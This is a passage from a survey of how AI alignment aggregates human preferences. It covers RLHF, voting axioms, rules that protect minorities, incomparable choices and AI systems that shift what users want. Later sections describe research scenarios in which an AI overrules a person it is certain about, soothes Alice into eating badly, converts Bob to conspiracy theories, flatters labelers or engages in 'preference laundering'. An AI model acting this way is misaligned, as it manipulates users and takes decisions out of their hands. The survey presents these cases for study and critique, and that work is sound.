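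This guarantee covers the worst case, and Nash learning often does no better than RLHF. When there are only two answers, both methods choose the one the majority prefers. If the students in the college example never make mistakes, both methods leave out the aid information.

The difference is larger once training has to stay close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the penalty for moving away keeps the model's responses varied, besides guarding against errors in the reward model. If the penalty is weak, an answer with a slightly higher reward can almost entirely displace the others. In the example with three answers, B's reward was 0.31 higher than A's. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives B 1.4 times as often as A when the penalty has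 a weight of 1, and 22 times as often when the weight is 0.1.

But the reference model can also rule out the answers that the reward model scores most reliably. Suppose β is 10, and 999 users in 1,000 value answer A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The remaining user values B at 1 and the others at 0. The reference model almost never gives C, so training can in practice only choose between A, with an average utility of about 0.1, and B, with 0.001. If nearly all the recorded comparisons involve C, the reward model scores A and B by how often they beat C. B beats C 0.10% of the time, because of its one supporter, and A beats C 0.06% of the time. RLHF therefore picks B, which gives users a hundredth of the average utility of A. Nash learning compares A and B directly, and A wins 73% of those votes.

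Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee for any reference model and any limit on distance from it. Their example depends on an extreme mismatch between the comparisons, which C dominates, and the reference model's answers, where C rarely appears. They leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two match.

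### Unanimous and majority preferences

To maximise average utility, a developer has to compare how strongly different people feel, which votes measure poorly. Majoritarians avoid the comparison by counting each person once. They can also argue that people who lose a vote will accept the result more readily if nobody's opinion counted more than theirs.

Voting theorists express such standards as axioms, which are conditions that a rule must always meet. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study two:

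- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

A reward model that can give any answer any score meets the Pareto condition but not the majority one, as the example with three answers showed. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, can break both. With detail and clarity as the features, their counterexample looks like this. Two thirds of annotators value detail and clarity equally, and one third want as little detail as possible:

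| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.40 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.42 |

Suppose annotators compare A, B and C. In every pair, two thirds prefer the more detailed answer, so the best-fitting scores have equal steps from A to B and from B to C. Detail alone produces these steps, so clarity gets a weight of zero. The model then scores D below C, although every annotator prefers D. Including D in the data doesn't necessarily help. Ge and colleagues added a near-copy of each answer, which barely changed the fitted weights, and the model still got the unanimous pair wrong.

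Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to training based on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. An answer could then earn a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They consider the axiom more important here than for human annotators, because a handful of principles will often all agree, which is rare in a large crowd.

### Repairing the reward model

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible model is not enough, since polynomials of any fixed degree can still break both axioms and small neural networks can still break Pareto optimality. Better data helps more. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, then under some further assumptions a linear reward respects unanimous preferences even between answers nobody compared. It can still contradict the majority ranking.

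Another approach is to write the axioms into the training problem. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use a linear programme, a standard method for minimising a total subject to constraints. When everyone or a majority prefers one answer to another, a constraint requires the preferred answer to score higher by some margin. If majorities form a cycle, the programme drops enough majority constraints to break it, but never a unanimous one. It also adds a correction, called slack, to each answer's score and minimises the total slack. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can't put the middle one first on its own, but it can with a correction of slightly more than 1.

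These corrections exist only for answers in the dataset, so a deployed model has to score new answers with the linear part alone. A second programme therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On a dataset of real annotators' individual preferences, the resulting linear reward broke the axioms 16% less often than one fitted with Bradley-Terry, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the violations.

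Developers can also change how much each comparison counts. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a method by Xiao and colleagues that weights the Bradley-Terry loss by majority verdicts. This method meets both axioms, but only if the model can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues address the problem of paraphrases by weighting each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so near-copies share a weight. Their proof assumes that people vote almost identically on near-copies. In the example where C was a clumsy paraphrase of B, everyone preferred B to C. Giving B and C each half of A's weight cuts B's lead in average win rate from 6.7 percentage points to 2.5, but B still comes first.

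*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that a more detailed representation of answers has a drawback. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. A coarse representation that can't distinguish A from C must give them the same score, even though people prefer C. A finer representation separates all three answers, but no reward function fits the votes, because the log odds around the cycle add up to 3 · log 2 instead of zero. The paper divides a reward model's excess error into a part due to lost information and a part due to cycles, and shows that a finer representation loses less information but tends to expose more cycles.

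This conflict doesn't mean developers should prefer coarse representations. In this example, the best fit gives all three answers the same score under either representation. More generally, a model with a finer representation can reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so its best possible fit to the same votes is at least as good. In the paper's experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, probably because data was limited or training was imperfect.

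### Protecting the group that does worst

Under majority rule, the same people can lose every vote. Those who want to protect minorities argue that a high average, or a majority's approval, does not justify a system that consistently fails one group. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) apply this argument by learning several reward models and training one policy to maximise the lowest reward among the groups.

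This max-min rule can give surprising results. In the college example, if the chatbot gives the aid information with probability p and the other content otherwise, the low-income students get 10p on average and the others get 1 − p. The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at p = 1/11, so the chatbot gives the aid information only about 9% of the time. The rule treats the well-off students as the worst-off group because nothing the chatbot writes is worth more than 1 to them.

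*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own ideal policy minus the reward it actually gets. If the chatbot gives the aid information with probability p, the regrets are 10 − 10p for the low-income students and p for the others. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 10/11, so the chatbot gives the aid information 91% of the time. This seems a much better way to protect a minority with a lot at stake. A weakness of both rules is that the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups, since a tiny group counts as much as a huge one.

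### Finding hidden groups

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that anonymous pairwise votes aren't enough to identify it. Suppose half the annotators weight the features of an answer by some list of numbers, and the other half use the same numbers with the signs reversed. One half then prefers an answer with the same probability that the other half rejects it, so every vote splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had any preferences.

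Asking people to choose the best of three answers can resolve this. Suppose the answers differ in a single feature, with values −1, 0 and 1, half the annotators weight it by 3 and half by −3, and β = 1. Each extreme answer gets 48% of the choices and the middle one gets 5%, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, with enough people and enough variety in the answers, one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features.

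Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from the same person can also be enough under similar assumptions. In the example, 91% of annotators would favor the same end of the scale in two comparisons of neighbouring answers, compared with 50% of indifferent annotators. The developer needs to know only that the same person made both comparisons, not who that person is.

To find the groups in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, one for each suspected type. They then repeat two steps:

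- For each annotator, they estimate the probability that she belongs to each type from how well each copy predicts her choices.
- They retrain each copy on everyone's choices, weighted by those probabilities.

If we start from even odds, and one copy gives each of an annotator's five choices a probability of 70% while another gives each 40%, the probability that she belongs to the first type is 94%. With only one pairwise choice, it would be 64%.

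### Why the average has a special status

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical argument for the average. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a learner could add 10 to all the low-income students' rewards and predict the same votes. Under the max-min rule, those students would then look better off whatever the chatbot wrote, so it would stop giving aid information. The average would still favor the same answer, because adding 10 to one group's rewards raises every answer's average by the same amount.

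They prove that, under mild conditions, only an affine rule, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant, can rank answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the votes. This excludes the max-min rule and multiplying people's rewards together. Among weighted sums, they favor counting everyone equally, since any other choice would need a strong justification.

The theorem shows that comparisons lack the information max-min needs, not that protecting the worst-off is wrong. A developer who also asked people which answers were acceptable might be able to establish a common zero. The theorem covers only rules that score an answer by its own rewards. Shirali and colleagues exempt the Borda count because it also depends on the other answers, and minimising the largest regret seems to be exempt for the same reason.

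Anonymous comparisons don't reveal average welfare either, but Shirali and colleagues show that having two comparisons from the same annotator allows an approximate correction to Direct Preference Optimization. If every group judges every pair of responses, a developer can train a policy directly towards the highest average welfare, but only by discarding all pairs on which the groups disagree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can use the discarded pairs, so using them requires training separate reward models.

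The table applies each rule to the college example, with students who never err and no penalty for leaving the reference model:

| Rule | How often the chatbot gives aid information | What it needs besides anonymous comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Never | Nothing |
| Nash learning | Never | Nothing |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | 9% | Each group's rewards, with a common scale and a common zero |
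| Smallest maximum regret | 91% | Each group's rewards, with a common scale |
| Highest average reward | Always | Strength of preference on a common scale, and the size of each group |

The common scale is hard to establish, because even many answers from one person show how strong her preferences are only relative to the noise in her choices.

People may also disagree about whether a rule has failed. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the opposite preferences, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium ones win 50.3% of the votes against either alternative, so RLHF ranks them highest. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Someone concerned about the worst-off would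 also choose medium summaries, because they are the only ones that every user values above 0.

### Asking the public

Aggregation rules can also disagree on real survey data. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for Republicans (45% of the sample), Democrats (48%) and those who leaned towards neither party (7%). The Borda count chose the third answer, although it was each group's second or third choice, while the average reward favored "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner, even though people's opinions stayed the same.

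This study reanalyzed a survey without training a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on public input. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot's behavior and vote on each other's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with broad support across opinion groups, turned them into a written set of principles and trained a language model to follow it. About half of the ideas overlapped with principles that the AI company Anthropic had written. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and performed equally well in tests of language and mathematics.

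Voting on principles lets people settle a question once instead of judging thousands of answers, but it still requires an aggregation rule because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the set of principles is itself the product of aggregation. Requiring support across groups protects each group from principles it strongly opposes, but it also lets one group block a principle that matters a great deal to another, such as one requiring the chatbot to always mention financial aid.

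## Options people cannot compare and preferences that change

The methods covered so far allow for noise, bias and inattention, but they assume that each person has a settled underlying ranking of the options. Suppose someone has two job offers, one that pays far better and one that is close to her elderly parents. She may know everything relevant about both jobs, think for weeks and still not prefer either.

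### Incomparable options are not equal

A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. The small-improvement test distinguishes this from indifference. Suppose she can't choose between two jobs, and job A then offers an extra €500 a year. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would lead her to choose job A. If she would like the money but still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

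Failing the test once isn't conclusive, because she may find close options hard to tell apart. But in the discernibility model described earlier, two improvements that are each large enough to notice always settle the choice. If the jobs are incomparable, even a series of pay rises may not settle it.

Benavoli and colleagues use two reward functions instead of one to represent a person who cannot compare two options. In the example of jobs A and B, one function scores pay and the other scores closeness to family. She prefers A to B only if A is better on both. A pay rise increases A's lead on the first, but A is still worse for family, so she still does not prefer it to B.

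### How a forced choice resembles a mistake

Now suppose she has to choose. In the paper's model, she gives pay a weight of w and family a weight of 1 − w, and picks the job with the higher total. She intends to use the weight t, but the weight she actually uses varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of τ. If A's lead is d₁ on pay and d₂ on family, she picks A when

w · d₁ + (1 − w) · d₂ > 0

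Let d₁ be 6, d₂ be −4 and t be 0.5. On Monday she happens to give pay a weight of 0.55. A's total lead is 0.55 × 6 − 0.45 × 4 = 1.5, so she picks A. On Thursday, after a phone call with her mother, the weight is 0.35 and A's total lead is 0.35 × 6 − 0.65 × 4 = −0.5, so she picks B.

The proof that she looks boundedly rational is short. If the weight varies only a little, it roughly follows a bell curve, so w = t + τz, where z is a standard normal variable. A's total lead is then its average lead, t · d₁ + (1 − t) · d₂, plus a random term, τz · (d₁ − d₂). It follows that

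P(A over B) = Φ((t · d₁ + (1 − t) · d₂) / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This is the noise model from the signalling version of the off-switch game, except that the amount of noise now depends on the pair. With τ = 0.1, A's average lead is 1 and the noise is also 1, so she picks A 84% of the time. If she chooses on two separate days, she contradicts herself 27% of the time. A learner that assumes one reward function will treat her choices of B as errors, although she has made none.

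For comparison, suppose A leads by 1.5 on pay and 0.5 on family. Its average lead is again 1, but now every weight favors A, so she always picks it. No single noise level fits both pairs. (For the same reason, her choices would generally fail the test for cycles in votes.)

As in the off-switch game, an AI that is certain of her preferences then has no reason to defer to her. If job B is the status quo and the AI has learned exactly how large job A's average lead is, it overrules her and accepts A, although she simply found the choice hard.

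Benavoli and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that current alignment procedures, which usually force people to choose, are "flawed from the start". The result applies to an AI with no uncertainty, and one with enough uncertainty may still defer. The result also depends on her weight varying. If she always resolved the conflict the same way, her choices would be consistent and give no sign that the options were incomparable.

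### Letting people answer "cannot choose"

If the form allows "cannot choose", she can give that answer on both Monday and Thursday, and the contradiction disappears from the data. The model has to change as well. If a developer records "cannot choose" as a tie and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the model gives A and B the same reward. Since she reliably prefers A with the extra €500 to plain A, the model predicts that she will just as reliably prefer it to B, but the small-improvement test shows that she does not. A "no preference" button has the same weakness unless the developer also asks about a slightly improved version of one option.

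A model with two reward functions can learn from a person saying that she can't choose between two options. If she picks option A, A must score higher on both functions, and if she can't choose, each option must score higher on one. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 100 choices among 60 options, and their learner recovered both functions up to a rescaling that preserves the order of the options. However, the simulated person followed the model exactly and the learner was given the number of functions, whereas a real person may be torn between more than two considerations.

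In this model, deferring to a rational person is never worse on both reward functions than acting alone, even if the AI is certain of her preferences. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, when two options are incomparable, acting without asking isn't worse on both functions either. The paper assumes that the AI takes no action in such cases, but a designer would have to build that rule in.

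### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to more than the assumption of a complete ranking. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

| Thesis | Main objections | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a reward function can represent | People make systematic errors, hold values they can't trade off, and construct preferences from reasons | Models of limited reasoning, with several reward functions per person |
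| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI on that basis | An agent can be rational without doing so, and the theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable | AI tools whose preferences are consistent only within their task |
| An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences | Her preferences change and depend on context | The standards of a good assistant |
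| An AI aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences | The total may not track welfare, and people can gain by misreporting | Norms that the people affected agree on, which differ between systems |

They propose aligning each AI system with the norms of its social role. For example, a pupil may prefer a tutor who does her homework for her, but a good tutor won't. They still consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

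A preference ranking doesn't record why someone holds it, which is one reason to look beyond preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts her career before her relationships. Her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Economists sometimes exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, but deciding which conditions to exclude requires a judgement that the ranking can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from addictions and fads. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

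The criticized approach is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined or described values. They also found that 53% treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because the readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. They drew the sample from papers citing four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper, so it probably overrepresents methods that learn from comparisons.

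Defenders of preference learning can reasonably reply that preferences can be measured, and that a developer can test a model of them against new choices. Norms must also be learned from people's judgements. To find out what a good tutor does, a developer has to ask people, who may be inattentive, misinformed or in disagreement. *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, aimed at shared principles but still needed votes to select them. A developer who moves from preferences to norms therefore still faces most of the problems of learning from feedback.

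The reply doesn't fully refute the critique, because some questions are easier to answer than others. A person who can't rank two jobs may easily agree that an assistant shouldn't accept either one without asking her.

### Noise, conflict or a change of mind

She may also have chosen A on Monday and B on Thursday because she changed her mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on the cause. If people's moral views have legitimately changed, a developer could give more weight to their recent choices, while random variation calls for methods that are robust to noise. Asking her on more days would help distinguish the two, because a change of mind should produce a run of As followed by a run of Bs, whereas a varying weight would mix them.

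Asking people to choose can also change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A forced choice between incomparable options may therefore create the preference it was supposed to measure.

### When an AI can change what people want

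An AI that talks to someone every day has many more opportunities to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

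To formalise this, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's current state of mind, θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In an ordinary assistance game, θ stays fixed. Here the AI's action aₜ affects both the next state of the world and the next state of mind:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The same event can then have several values, because each θ has its own reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The designer has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step before the AI can maximise anything.

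In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now values each showing at −100, and Bob the believer values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI shows him conspiracy theories ten times. The total is −1,000 by the original Bob's values, −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the values he holds at each showing, and +1,000 by the final Bob's values. Doing nothing is the better choice only by the original Bob's values.

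Always following a person's original preferences can go wrong, because they may be the worse ones. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, the AI should, by that standard, keep him one and convert him again if he starts to have doubts. Following the original preferences also doesn't always preserve them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. An AI serving that ambition would push him into the life of a poet and keep encouraging him to write, even though he would by then hate that life.

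They compare eight standards:

| Whose wants count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any change counts as a success if she ends up approving of it |
| The person at the start | Her early views are locked in, and her later self may be miserable |
| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
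| The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her wants develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The AI is less capable and may still influence her |
| One version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which version that is, and serving it may still change her |
| Every version of her, each of which must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option |

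Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to the second, because labelers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Training can therefore reward the AI for flattering or persuading them.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Bob's case, conversion brings a benefit only from the third showing, so an AI that planned two steps ahead would gain nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues prove that when a change is irreversible and leads to a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment will bring the change about if it plans far enough ahead. But short planning encourages clickbait, which attracts users now but loses their trust later, and an AI that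 planned further ahead would avoid it.

We can't determine which standard is right from the mathematics. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues don't regard the problem as hopeless, since people regularly help each other in acceptable ways without settling the question.

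### Proposals for governing the change

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on how it does so. Their AI tries to increase a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
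- **Bounded influence:** it should not change her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence limits how far a person's expected preferences can differ from those she would have under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time. For a teaching system, the baseline could be a human tutor rather than simply the absence of AI.

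This is more practical than requiring every possible version of a person to approve, a standard that Kanwal and Tran expect would often recommend inaction. But some of the constraints protect people better than others. Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because once he believed the conspiracy theory he would look back on the change with approval. Epistemic integrity might, since conspiracy theories usually involve false factual claims, but it would not help someone whom an AI had gradually made more materialistic without telling her anything false. Only a limit on influence would clearly apply in her case, and the paper does not settle how to measure the change, how much to allow or which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing outcomes with no intervention is the wrong test when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

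Their evidence comes from earlier studies. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering the news feed changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Kanwal and Tran also found in earlier work that correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed their educational preferences. These studies are good evidence that technology and information can influence people, but none tested whether the five constraints would keep that influence within acceptable limits.

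*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning each user's preferences separately, which would avoid many problems of pooled votes. It also warns that a model with detailed knowledge of a user's values and emotional vulnerabilities could gradually shift what she wants in commercially or politically useful directions. The paper calls this "preference laundering" because the system would appear to serve her wishes while shaping them. Her feedback would not reveal the problem, since she would approve of the result.
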